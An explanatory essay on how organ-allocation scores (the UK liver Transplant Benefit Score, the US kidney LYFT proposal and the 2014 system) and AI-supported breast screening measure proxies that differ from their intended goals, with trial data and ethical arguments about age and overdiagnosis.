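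The older and younger patients had very different benefit scores, although they were equally ill by the usual measures. In both groups, median UKELD was 56 and MELD, a similar score used in other countries, was 16.

| Median prediction, in days | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 263 | 861 |
| Survival with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

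Subtracting the first row from the second gives 1,336 days for the older group and 712 for the younger. These are close to the median scores but not identical, because the difference between two medians need not equal the median of the individual differences.

The older group's expected survival without a transplant (the first row) is 598 days shorter, which accounts for 96% of the 624-day gap between 1,336 and 712. With a transplant, both groups can expect to be alive for about 4.3 or 4.4 of the five years, and the older group's figure in the model is 26 days higher.

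The score therefore mostly measures urgency, or how soon a patient is likely to die without a transplant. Narayanan and colleagues find this ironic, since the main argument for replacing the old system was that the new one would also consider survival after the operation. The formula does include that survival, but the five-year limit makes the estimate nearly the same for everyone.

Three-quarters of the older patients scored above 1,116, while three-quarters of the younger ones scored below 1,095. Some older patients could score high enough to be likely to receive an offer with a UKELD below 49, the minimum for joining the list. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which indicates very urgent disease, to score that high.

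The limit is only part of the explanation. The model predicts that younger patients will survive more than three times as long without a transplant as older patients with similar blood results. If that is right, the older patients need transplants more urgently, and a score with any time horizon should take that into account. But Attia and colleagues warn that biases in the waiting-list data might make the predictions less accurate.

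Prosepe and colleagues explain that survival without a transplant is hard to estimate because doctors tend to operate on patients as they get sicker. The outcomes of those who remain untreated therefore don't represent how everyone would have fared without an operation. Statisticians can correct for this by weighting the untreated patients differently, provided the records contain whatever influenced the doctors' decisions. When Prosepe and colleagues tested this on simulated patients, the correction helped most with the sickest, who are also the most likely to receive a liver.

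### Gains over 16 years in the United States

US records give some idea of the effect of a longer horizon. Alim, Lawendy and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation*, matched adults who had received a transplant with similar adults on the waiting list who had not, and compared their average survival over the next 16 years.

| Age | Years alive without a transplant | Years alive with a transplant | Gain |
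|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 7.64 | 12.57 | 4.93 |
| 30–49 | 5.81 | 12.24 | 6.43 |
| 50–69 | 4.81 | 11.11 | 6.30 |
| 70 and over | 2.82 | 6.49 | 3.67 |

Over this period, the oldest group lived about six years less after a transplant than the youngest, a difference that a five-year count could not have shown. The pattern of gains is also very different from that of the UK scores, with people in their thirties and forties gaining slightly more than those in their fifties and sixties.

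The youngest adults still gained less than people aged 50 to 69, because they survived much longer without a transplant. A sixteen-year limit also leaves out most of a 25-year-old's possible future. So the US figures support the complaint that five years is too short, but they do not show that the youngest patients would rank first over every longer period.

These figures can't simply replace the UK ones. The two countries have different patients and health systems, and the US researchers left out anyone who died within a year of a transplant, which makes transplants look more beneficial. The matched patients had fairly mild disease, with an average MELD of about 14. Only about a tenth of the patients without a transplant had five or more years of follow-up, so the later part of their survival curve depends on relatively few people.

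### Longer predicted survival with cancer

The score's other known fault was in its predictions. In a 2023 exchange in The Lancet that began with the letter *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues showed that the model predicted longer survival on the waiting list for patients with liver cancer than for otherwise identical patients without it. Longer predicted survival without a transplant lowers the score, so a cancer diagnosis moved a patient down the list.

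Narayanan and colleagues trace the problem to how the developers built the model, with different data sources and separate sets of equations for patients with and without cancer. They suggest that the cancer patients in the data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Each set of equations could look reasonable by itself, so the fault became visible only when someone put the same patient through both.

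Patients with cancer rarely received a liver through the score in the scheme's first three years, excluding the Covid-19 suspension. They made up 18% to 20% of adults joining the non-urgent list in those years, according to the ninety-month review.

Giving cancer patients lower priority on average could have been defensible. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma*, which uses US data, concludes that people without this common liver cancer were likely to gain more from a transplant because their livers worked less well. But this difference between the two groups gives no reason to expect that a tumour would lengthen the life of an otherwise identical patient.

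NHS Blood and Transplant updated the model's estimates on 4 October 2022 to correct the fault. In May 2023 it made another change, so that being in hospital no longer affected the score of patients without cancer. Neither change removed the five-year limit.

### The case for the scheme

Allen and colleagues report that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years and that patients survived longer from the day they joined the list. Survival after the operation did not worsen. Attia and colleagues add that death rates on the list became more equal across ages, as more livers went to older patients and fewer to younger ones. Reducing deaths among the people most likely to die waiting is valuable and meets one of the scheme's two aims.

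The cause of the improvement is less certain, because the scheme introduced the score and replaced regional sharing with a national list at the same time. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that better measurement of need, the national list, or both were responsible. A national list alone could help very ill patients who had been waiting in regions with few donors.

Later figures are more mixed. In each of the three years before the scheme, 10% or 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. The later period includes the pandemic, when several centres temporarily closed.

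The formula also leaves out a good argument for urgency. The score compares a transplant now with no transplant at all, but a patient who misses one liver may receive the next. If the older patient has about nine months to live and the younger one more than two years, offering the first liver to the older patient may save both. Prosepe and colleagues make the related point that the best policy over time would account for how each patient's benefit changes with waiting. The argument weakens if a new older patient with a higher score joins the list before each liver becomes available, because the younger patient then gets sicker while waiting and never reaches the top.

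Every other rule would also disadvantage someone. Ranking by lifetime gain would often pass over a 65-year-old with months to live in favour of a 30-year-old who could wait. Ranking by MELD ignores survival after the operation. Prosepe and colleagues studied 9,868 patients from the Eurotransplant region, where several European countries share organs, and found that some patients with middling MELD scores had more to gain than others with very high ones. They estimate that choosing the patient with the greatest three-year benefit, rather than the highest MELD, would have gained an extra 0.46 years of life per liver. This is probably somewhat optimistic, since they used the same model to choose the patients and to calculate the gain. The estimate is still a reason to improve how benefit is measured before giving up on measuring it.

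### What patients noticed

In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned in official feedback that a five-year limit would underestimate what younger patients stood to gain. The group also said that young adults would have to compete directly with everyone else, and that a long wait could deprive them of a career or a family. The developers kept the limit. Narayanan and colleagues, who quote the feedback, suggest that the developers may not have realised how strongly the limit would affect the ranking by age.

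The pattern became widely known through a public web application that calculates the score for any set of patient details. Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, had built it with his team. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who needed a liver, found it after the health service had repeatedly told her that she would not understand the algorithm. It let her see how patients her age scored without knowing the equations.

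The Financial Times reported Meredith's story in November 2023. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the paper that for patients under 45, "no matter how ill, it is impossible for you to score high enough". The Edinburgh study supports a weaker claim, since some younger patients with very severe disease could reach a high score. Meredith also learned that her doctors could not override the score and that she could not appeal.

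In April 2025, seven patient organisations responded to a formal review of the scheme. Their joint submission, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), acknowledges that fewer people now die waiting. It asks the health service to count more of the years gained after year five, now that longer follow-up exists, and to publish the calculation in a form patients can understand. It also asks for quality of life to influence who gets a liver. One patient who waited more than three years and had a transplant at 39 wrote, "I wasn't living; I was existing." PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease typically diagnosed in a patient's twenties or thirties.

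### Complaints about the measure and about the goal

Some of these complaints are about how the scheme counts life-years, rather than whether it should maximise them. The five-year limit is the clearest example, and longer follow-up would at least reduce the problem. The cancer fault was also a measurement error. Someone who cared only about life-years would want to correct both.

Other complaints would remain even if the score predicted lifetime gains perfectly. If a patient spends three years too exhausted to work but gets a liver in time, a count of life-years records no loss. Another complaint is about what people deserve, which survival data cannot settle. Trivedi told the Financial Times that patients found the age pattern especially unfair because many younger people were born with liver disease, while older people more often developed it through drinking.

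A complaint about age may be about measurement, for example that the score underestimates how long young patients will live with a new liver. It may also rest on the view that young people have a stronger claim because they have had less life so far. A lifetime measure would often satisfy both complaints, but not always. Suppose a 30-year-old has another illness and would gain only 10 years from a transplant, while an otherwise healthy 50-year-old would gain 20. The lifetime measure favours the 50-year-old, although the 30-year-old has had less life and would still die younger.

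Narayanan and colleagues argue that predictive systems tend to favour utilitarian goals, the most good for the most people, because these are easier to calculate than desert or fairness. They do not object to utilitarian allocation if the public chooses it deliberately. The UK scheme did start from an explicit choice, because the 2013 working group was told to minimise deaths and maximise survival. Those instructions give no reason to ignore survival after five years.

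### The review and its recommendations

The review committee's draft would change both the measure and the goal. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response dated 29 September 2025, lists several of the recommendations:

- A needs-based score would include quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD.
- The new score would not use age as an unadjusted variable.
- Patients would have an appeals process immediately, and later a tool for calculating their own priority.
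- People with cancer and less common reasons for a transplant would join the same system as everyone else, with standard extra points for certain diagnoses.

A needs-based score would remove the mismatch by changing the question from who would gain the most years of life to who most needs a liver. The ranking might change less than this suggests, because the present score already depends mostly on survival without a transplant. The new treatment of age could have a larger effect.

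However, a score that ignores age will underestimate older patients' need if they really do die sooner than younger patients with the same blood results. Narayanan and colleagues see dropping age as one possible remedy, but they prefer collecting better data or limiting how far recipients' ages may depart from what society considers fair. A score based on need also ignores the decades a transplant might add to a young patient's life, so it would only partly address the 2015 complaint.

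PSC Support backs the recommendations, but until the new system has proved fair, it wants transplant centres to keep control of livers from donors whose hearts have stopped. That control has let doctors help some patients whom the score disadvantages. The charity is also worried about delay because, according to the draft, some changes agreed more than five years earlier had not been made.

The committee could only make recommendations, which go to the medical director and senior managers of NHS Blood and Transplant, according to the British Liver Trust, another charity. The policy that took effect on 3 October 2025 still ranked patients by the Transplant Benefit Score and still used age. In November, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025) reported that staff were examining what effect the recommendations would have. It is unclear whether any of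 them took effect in 2026.

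## Life-years gained in place of a fair claim in US kidney allocation

The UK liver scheme aims to gain life-years but counts only those in the first five years. In the 2000s, the United States considered ranking kidney patients by a measure with no such limit. Few people doubted that younger patients would usually gain more years from a transplant, but there was disagreement about whether this gave them a better claim to a kidney. More accurate predictions could not have settled that disagreement.

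People whose kidneys fail can often live for years on dialysis. By 2003, waiting time had become the main criterion for allocating kidneys from deceased donors. That year the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the US rules for sharing donated organs, began reviewing kidney allocation. According to OPTN's *Kidney Allocation Concepts* (2008), kidneys likely to last a long time often went to people with few years to live. Younger people who received older kidneys often outlived them and rejoined the waiting list. Federal rules require OPTN to share organs equitably and to make the best use of them, but they don't specify how to balance the two goals.

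### How LYFT counted years

The proposed measure was called Life Years From Transplant, or LYFT. It estimated a treatment effect, which was how much longer a patient could expect to live with a particular kidney than on dialysis. The calculation had four steps:

1. Statistical models estimated two survival curves for the patient, one with the available kidney and one on dialysis.
2. The median of each curve, the point at which half of similar patients would have died, gave two expected lifespans.
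3. Each year on dialysis counted as 0.8 of a year, because patients reported a lower quality of life on it. This included dialysis after a transplanted kidney had failed.
4. Subtracting one total from the other gave the LYFT score.

In OPTN's example, a 55-year-old with diabetes would live 7.6 years with a transplant and 4.0 without, a gain of 3.6 years before adjusting for quality of life. If the new kidney lasted the full 7.6 years, the adjusted gain would be 7.6 − 0.8 × 4.0 = 4.4.

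The kidney committee had tried counting only the first 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 years. As with the UK liver score, the choice of cut-off changed who ranked first. The committee rejected every cut-off because people live so long after a kidney transplant.

At a public forum in Dallas in 2007, the committee presented a system that ranked patients mainly by LYFT. It gained more life-years than any other system the committee had simulated, but older people received far fewer transplants. Patients also wanted their priority to rise as they waited. The 2008 version therefore combined LYFT with time on dialysis:

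score = 0.8(1 − D) × LYFT + (0.2 + 0.8D) × T + 4C/100

D is the donor kidney's score, from 0 (likely to last longest) to 1 (likely to last the shortest time), and T is the patient's years on dialysis. C is the percentage of donors whose kidneys the patient's immune system would probably reject. Doctors call patients with a high C highly sensitised.

Suppose two patients are not sensitised. The younger would gain 9 years and has spent 1 year on dialysis, while the older would gain 3 and has spent 6. For the best possible kidney, the younger patient scores 7.4 and the older 3.6. For a kidney halfway down the scale, the younger scores 4.2 and the older 4.8. The order changes when D is about 0.43, a point that depends on the formula's weights, which cannot be derived from survival data. The committee limited LYFT's share to 80% partly so that young patients would still have a reason to look for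 a living donor.

### Who would have moved up or down

OPTN estimated that a year's transplants already gained 48,187 life-years over dialysis and that the combined score would add 3,402, an increase of 7%. The score would also have changed who received the kidneys.

| Patients | Share of transplants under the existing rules | Share under the 2008 score |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–34 | 12.9% | 21.6% |
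| Aged 50–64 | 37.8% | 29.5% |
| Aged 65 and over | 12.2% | 8.5% |
| Aged 50 and over, with diabetes | 20% | 12% |
| Black | 32.5% | 37.7% |

The score would have moved many transplants from older to younger adults, even though it still counted time spent waiting. Using LYFT alone would have moved more.

### Objections to the plan and replies

Opposition was strong at the second public forum, held in St Louis in 2009. Some critics objected on practical grounds, because a patient's priority could change so much from one kidney to the next that hospitals would not know whose medical tests to keep up to date. Others had told the committee that patients with low scores might lose hope and even stop dialysis. The hardest objection to answer was that older people would get fewer transplants, because this followed from the aim of maximising life-years.

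The committee then proposed a simpler rule that gave priority to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. Federal officials objected to this rule, not to LYFT. The Age Discrimination Act of 1975 restricts the use of age in programmes that receive federal money. Eidelson (2013), in *Kidney Allocation and the Limits of the Age Discrimination Act*, reports the government's advice that the 15-year limit looked arbitrary, since a patient 16 years from the donor's age hardly differs medically from one 14 years away. The officials accepted age as one input to a survival estimate, where it could stand in for conditions such as heart disease that OPTN's data did not record.

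Eidelson finds this distinction puzzling. Both plans use age to estimate how long someone will live, and under both a patient can miss out on a kidney by being a year too old. He compares the case with a medical school that turns away applicants over 35 because younger graduates will practise for longer, an example the government used in 1979 to show what the law forbids. OPTN has a better defence than the school, since its own regulations require it to make the best use of organs.

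Eidelson's main objection to ranking patients by life-years gained is about respect. The ranking treats older people as having fewer years to save, not as worth less. But he thinks this difference is very small, and that the public may well take the ranking to mean that older people matter less. Estimating their remaining years more accurately would not help with this problem.

Supporters replied that waiting time was not neutral either, because it favoured people healthy enough to survive the wait. They also argued that giving long-lasting kidneys to people who would live to use them would reduce repeat transplants and leave more kidneys for everyone else. John Friedewald, one of the committee's leaders, and his colleagues also had to deal with exaggerated claims, including one that nobody over 60 would get a kidney, which MDedge, a medical news outlet, called "erroneous and also, frankly,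 outrageous".

Patients in Britain have disagreed similarly. In *Patient preferences, knowledge and beliefs about kidney allocation*, a man who had received a transplant favoured the young because a 90-year-old "has lived their life". A woman on the waiting list answered that "just because you're older, you still want to live". Neither was mistaken about survival. *Estimating the Benefit of Transplant Over Dialysis in Candidates Over 55 Years* (Stedman, Ahearn and colleagues, 2025) proposes better estimation methods for older patients. These could help a 70-year-old decide whether to have a transplant, but they can't determine whether a 30-year-old should have the kidney instead.

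### The system adopted in 2014

OPTN's board approved a compromise in 2013 that took effect in 2014. OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* (2012) explains how it works. One index rates kidneys by how long they are expected to last. Another, Estimated Post-Transplant Survival (EPTS), rates adults by how long they are expected to live after a transplant, using only age, years on dialysis, diabetes and any earlier transplant. The 20% of adults with the longest expected survival get priority for the 20% of kidneys expected to last longest.

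Expected survival plays no part in allocating the other four-fifths of kidneys. Most patients compete mainly on waiting time, which earns them one point a year and now counts from the start of dialysis, even if they joined the list much later. Highly sensitised patients receive extra points, up to 202 for those who would reject almost any kidney. Waiting time also helps decide the order within the top fifth.

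EPTS is simpler than LYFT, but it predicts only how long someone will live after a transplant, without subtracting how long they would live on dialysis. In 2008 the committee had rejected a ranking of this kind because it ignored urgency. People with type 1 diabetes, for example, often do well after a transplant but badly on dialysis. Under the new system, this flaw was accepted for the best kidneys in return for a score that people could understand.

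The simplification reduced accuracy only slightly. EPTS correctly ranks two recipients by how long they will live about 69% of the time, compared with about 71% when using every available factor.

The best-known forecast for the new system, an extra 8,380 life-years a year, also measures survival rather than benefit. OPTN calculated it by multiplying the number of transplants by the median years lived after one. The old rules gave 11,531 × 11.82 = 136,296 years, and the new ones 11,365 × 12.73 = 144,676. But patients would have lived some of those years on dialysis anyway. In the same simulations, the median gain over staying on the waiting list was 5.01 years under the old rules and 5.27 under the new. Multiplying those figures by the number of transplants gives an increase of about 2,100 life-years a year, about a quarter of the published figure.

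*The Kidney Allocation System* (Friedewald, Samana and colleagues, 2013) compares the plan with the options the committee dropped. The table uses the more generous counting method.

| Rule | Life-years added by one year's transplants | Share of transplants to people aged 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Most life-years, national sharing | 34,026 | 10% |
| Most life-years, local sharing | 25,794 | 29% |
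| Matching by age and longevity | 15,223 | 46% |
| Matching by age | 14,044 | 45% |
| Matching by longevity (the plan adopted) | 8,380 | 52% |

They say plainly that the committee gave up life-years to keep transplants available to people of all ages. The table is valuable because it shows how many life-years the committee gave up, but it cannot show whether that was too many.

### Results after 2014

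In the first year, highly sensitised patients received a much larger share of kidneys, but their share then fell as the backlog cleared. Black patients' share rose too, and fewer of the longest-lasting kidneys went to older recipients. The committee had wanted these changes.

The new system may also have led to excess deaths among recipients. *Burden of excess mortality after implementation of the new kidney allocation system* (2019) points out that the groups with new priority, including people who joined the list long after starting dialysis, were already at higher risk. It warns that most of the excess deaths may have been among middle-aged recipients, a pattern that a comparison of young and old would miss. OPTN had also hoped to waste fewer kidneys, but HCPLive (2026) reports that about 20% of those from deceased donors still go unused each year.

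*Fixing a Mismatch*, published in 2025, argues for matching donors and recipients by age, an idea the committee dropped in 2011.

### Ten years of open argument

In *Voices in the Code* (2022), Robinson uses interviews and unpublished archives to describe the redesign from 2004 to 2014, in which patients, surgeons, data scientists, officials and advocates took part. Robinson finds much to criticise and admire, and treats the case as evidence of both the promise and the limits of public participation, forecasting and audits.

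Participation clearly changed the result. A committee of experts working alone might have adopted the 2007 plan, which gained the most life-years. At public forums, patients could explain why waiting should count, and the simulations showed everyone who would lose under each rule. But the process did not produce agreement. Of 225 responses to the final proposal, 121 supported it, according to OPTN's *Interim Report to the Board of Directors* (2013).

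The simulations imply that starting the 2014 system five years earlier would have gained about 10,000 more life-years, even on the stricter count. Some of the delay looks avoidable, since the committee spent about two years on age matching before learning that it might be illegal. But a faster decision could have led to a lawsuit or lost the trust of the families who agree to donate. The public debate was worth having, though it probably didn't need to take a decade.

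### Asking people to set the weights

In December 2018, OPTN's board approved continuous distribution, a new framework for all organs. OPTN's *Update on Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata* explains that each patient would receive points for medical urgency, survival after a transplant, biological difficulty in finding a match, access to care and the efficiency of placing the organ. A single total would replace fixed boundaries such as the top fifth, so someone has to decide how much each goal counts toward it.

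*Update on Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata* (Larkin and White, 2022) describes the progress of the kidney and pancreas committees, which asked the public to help weight their goals. They used the analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare two goals at a time and state how much more important one is. If someone considers survival twice as important as access, and access three times as important as efficiency, survival gets a weight of 60%, access 30% and efficiency 10%. When a person's answers conflict, the method finds the weights that fit them best.

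The answers are hard to interpret without knowing what each scale measures. A 60% weight on survival means something different if the scale runs from 5 to 30 years than if it runs from 5 to 10. People also need to know who would gain and lose, and simulations can help with this. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, describes two rounds of them in *Second Round of Simulated Modeling Results for Continuous Distribution of Kidney*, starting with extreme policies and then testing more refined ones.

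Lungs already have a combined score, and *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026) reports early evidence of more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list. For kidneys, the work has stalled. In February 2025, HRSA (2025) told OPTN that its data showed "potentially widespread non-compliance" with the rules on who should be offered an organ. The agency then ordered a pause in related work on continuous distribution until OPTN had dealt with organs going to patients out of order. Officials were still reviewing draft remedies in January 2026, according to HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026). In November, *Reconsidering Age Boundaries in Kidney Transplant Allocation* (Engen and Barletta, 2026) still described a continuous approach to age as hypothetical.

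### An experiment with public preferences

Researchers have also tried to learn the weights from people's choices about individual patients. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Borg and colleagues studied kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible living donors swap donors.

They first asked people which facts about a patient should count. Then they showed participants pairs of invented patients and asked who should get the kidney. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and either had skin cancer in remission or was otherwise healthy, which makes eight possible profiles. A statistical model gave each profile a weight w, with the chance of someone choosing patient i over patient j equal to wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ). A patient with a weight of 1 would be chosen over one with a weight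 of 0.25 80% of the time.

Participants tended to favour patients who were young, drank little and had no cancer. The researchers used the weights only to break ties between sets of swaps that produced the most transplants possible. In simulations, this noticeably changed which patients received kidneys. The exact weights mattered little as long as the profiles stayed in the same order.

Breaking ties this way is fairly easy to defend, because it doesn't reduce the number of transplants and the algorithm has to choose somehow. A committee could also learn from the survey that its own weights differ from the public's. But a majority can be unfair, and people's preference against heavy drinkers doesn't show that heavy drinkers have a weaker claim. Average weights also hide disagreement. A follow-up, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), addresses this by estimating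 the range of people's preferences and drawing weights from it at random, so that minority views sometimes determine who is chosen.

Experts' answers can also depend on the question they are asked. In *Defining the ethical considerations surrounding kidney transplantation*, many transplant experts considered it unfair to favour patients who would live a long time with an organ, yet most of the experts accepted matching the healthiest organs to the healthiest patients when organs are scarce.

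A choice also doesn't show why someone made it, as with complaints about the UK liver score. Someone who picks the 30-year-old over the 70-year-old may want to save the most years, or may think the younger person has had less of a life so far.

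## Cancers found in place of harm prevented in breast screening

Breast screening programmes invite women who mostly feel well, take X-rays called mammograms and decide whom to recall for more tests. The intended question is whether recall will leave a woman better off. Software that reads mammograms learns to answer a narrower question, which is whether the image shows a cancer that a biopsy would confirm.

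The two questions often have the same answer, because a recall can find a dangerous tumour while it is still small enough to cure. But a biopsy can also confirm a cancer that would never have harmed the woman, or one that doctors could have treated just as well a year later. She may then have surgery and other treatment with little or no benefit. A biopsy cannot measure the effect of treatment, which is what the intended question is about.

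### How a mammogram gets its label

The software learns from old mammograms that its developers labelled "cancer" or "not cancer". It picks up features that go with the cancer label, such as the shape, density and edges of a lump. The cancer label comes from a pathologist, a doctor who examined a sample of the tissue under a microscope. One commercial system, Transpara, was trained and tested on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

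*Machine Learning and the Cancer-Diagnosis Problem* (Adamson and Welch, 2019) argues that pathology is a weaker standard than it looks. Pathologists who look at the same sample can disagree about whether it is cancer. They seldom disagree about large, obvious tumours, but many small, early ones are hard to classify, and screening finds a lot of these. Even when pathologists agree that a sample meets the microscopic definition of cancer, the cancer might never have caused symptoms or death. Adamson and Welch restated the argument for general readers in a Miami Herald opinion article, *Using artificial intelligence to diagnose cancer could mean unnecessary treatment*.

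Where pathologists disagree, some labels are probably wrong. Harmless cancers are harder to deal with, because they are correctly labelled as cancer but the label doesn't show whether finding them spares the woman any harm. Testing the software on held-back mammograms doesn't help, because pathologists labelled those too, so every harmless cancer it finds counts as a success.

Adamson and Welch expected software to find subtler abnormalities, which would lead to more biopsies and more borderline samples. They had the same worry about software that reads the tissue samples. In a passage quoted by Healthcare IT News, they warned that handling more tissue from more patients "will only increase opportunities for overdiagnosis".

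They propose that a panel of pathologists examine every biopsy used in training and give it one of three labels: all agree it is cancer, all agree it is not, or they disagree. Patients whose biopsies divided the panel could then consider less invasive treatment. This would be expensive and solve only part of the problem. Disagreement shows that a sample looks borderline, not that it is harmless, and a panel could be unanimous about a cancer that a frail woman of 74 will not live long enough to notice. But the software would at least no longer be trained to treat every borderline case as having a definite answer.

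### Lead time, overdiagnosis and interval cancers

Lead time is the period between finding a cancer at screening and the date when it would have caused symptoms. Suppose a woman's cancer would produce a noticeable lump when she is 68 and kill her at 72. Screening finds it when she is 64, so the lead time is four years. If the earlier treatment makes no difference, she still dies at 72, but her survival time, which is counted from diagnosis, is eight years instead of four.

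Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would not have caused symptoms in the woman's remaining lifetime. Some of these cancers never progress. Others are growing, but the woman would die of something else first. Overdiagnosis therefore depends on her age and health as well as on the tumour. The same biopsy result could be a useful early finding for a woman of 50 and an overdiagnosis for one of 74.

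Nobody can tell at diagnosis whether a particular woman has been overdiagnosed. Doctors treat most of the cancers they find, and afterwards they can't tell whether they cured a dangerous cancer or removed a harmless one.

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due, usually because the woman has symptoms. Around 30% of cancers in screened women are interval cancers, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. Some grow so fast that there was nothing to see at the last screening. Others were already there but did not show up on the mammogram, or the radiologist missed them. Interval cancers tend to be aggressive, with a relatively poor outlook. ecancer cites estimates that a radiologist could have spotted 20–30% of them on the earlier mammogram.

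### More cancers found and no fewer deaths

A more sensitive reader, human or software, could find many more cancers without saving anyone. Suppose, for example, that 10,000 women attend screening and 100 of them have a cancer that a biopsy would confirm.

| What early treatment would do | Cancers present | Found by reader A | Found by reader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent a death | 10 | 10 | 10 |
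| Work no better than treatment after symptoms | 60 | 40 | 55 |
| Fail, because the cancer is fatal anyway | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Nothing, because the cancer is harmless | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 65 | 90 |

Reader B finds 25 more cancers than reader A, and a biopsy confirms all of them. B has a much higher sensitivity, the usual measure, at 90% against 65%. Survival is also higher among the women whose cancer B finds, as 85 of those 90 women (94%) do not die of it, compared with 60 of A's 65 (92%). But each reader prevents ten deaths, and ten women die of breast cancer either way. The main difference is that B's programme treats ten more women for cancers that would never have harmed them.

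The example is deliberately unfavorable to B. If A had missed two of the ten cancers in the top row, B would have saved two lives. Some of the 15 women whose cancers B found earlier might also need milder treatment, which is a benefit even if they don't live longer. Whether a real system is like B depends on which additional cancers it finds, and sensitivity doesn't measure that.

### How common overdiagnosis is

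Ryser, Lange and colleagues (2022), in *Estimation of Breast Cancer Overdiagnosis in a U.S. Breast Screening Cohort*, used the records of 35,986 American women to estimate how long breast cancers grow before they cause symptoms, and how many never do. The average for progressive cancers was 6.6 years. After accounting for the risk of dying from other causes, they estimated that 15.4% (plausible range 9.4% to 26.5%) of the cancers found by screening women every two years from 50 to 74 are overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused symptoms in the woman's lifetime.

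More than half of this overdiagnosis occurs in women who would have died of something else first, so the estimate rises with age, from 11.5% at a first screening at 50 to 23.6% at a last screening at 74.

Other published estimates of overdiagnosis run from 0% to 54%. Researchers disagree about how to define and estimate it, and some express it as a share of all cancers while others use only those found at screening. Dibden, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term effectiveness and overdiagnosis in the NHS breast screening programme*, followed 2.5 million women in England and Wales for up to 33 years. They found only 2% to 4% more breast cancer diagnoses among women who attended screening than expected without it.

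This figure is lower partly because it compares the extra diagnoses with all breast cancers over those decades, including many that appeared long after a woman's last screening. The programme also used older, less sensitive film mammography and stopped at age 64. Dibden and colleagues think overdiagnosis may be slightly more common today. One in seven is the more relevant estimate for a woman who has just learned that screening found a cancer, though it depends heavily on a model.

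Neither figure applies directly to the extra cancers that software finds. Radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, and the share of them that is harmless could be higher or lower than average.

### The Swedish trial

The best evidence on what AI adds to breast screening comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers over the next two years.

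In the group without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, Transpara first gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with low and intermediate scores, and two read those with the highest score, about 7% of the total. The software also marked suspicious areas on the image. Radiologists still decided whom to recall and often overruled the software. They had instructions to recall the women with the most extreme scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but recalled only 39% of them.

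| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers with almost the same number of false alarms, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. Interval cancers were 12% less common, but this difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval, 35% less common to 18% more common).

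The researchers designed the trial to check that AI would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%, and the result met that criterion. The press report overstates the result by saying that AI "reduces" later diagnoses by 12%. The trial gives good evidence that a programme can replace much of its double reading with single reading without a large increase in interval cancers, but weaker evidence that interval cancers will fall.

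### Why interval cancers come closer to the question

Finding harmless cancers does not reduce the number of interval cancers, because a harmless cancer would not have caused symptoms before the next screening appointment. A fall in interval cancers means that screening has caught some tumours that would soon have caused symptoms. It is still a proxy for benefit, since some of the women with those tumours would have done equally well with treatment a few months later.

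Sensitivity, however, rises when screening finds more harmless cancers. In the trial, it is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, or 338 / (338 + 82) for the AI group. Each harmless cancer found adds one to both the top and the bottom of the fraction. If radiologists without AI had found 65 extra harmless cancers and nothing else, none of the women would have been helped, but sensitivity would have risen from 73.8% to 327 / 420, or 77.9%. That is more than half of the improvement seen with AI.

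Counting interval cancers, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other, a difference of 65. Since the trial assigned women at random to groups of nearly equal size, about the same number in each should have had cancer. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the 65 extra cancers must be ones that would have turned up at a later screening or caused symptoms years later, some may be overdiagnosed, and chance may explain part of the gap.

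Two years is too short to separate these possibilities. *Influence of follow-up, screening age, interval, and compliance on overdiagnosis*, a modelling study of Dutch screening, estimates the overdiagnosed share of in situ cancers, which have not spread beyond the place where they began, at 27.0% after two years of follow-up and 19.6% after 25. The share falls because some of the apparent excess turns out to be early detection.

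### The types and stages of the extra cancers

Of the 76 extra cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ. Hernström and colleagues consider most of them clinically relevant, and some of the findings support this. The software group had 16 cases of triple-negative cancer, an aggressive type, compared with 6 in the other group. Most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes, so treatment had a good chance of working.

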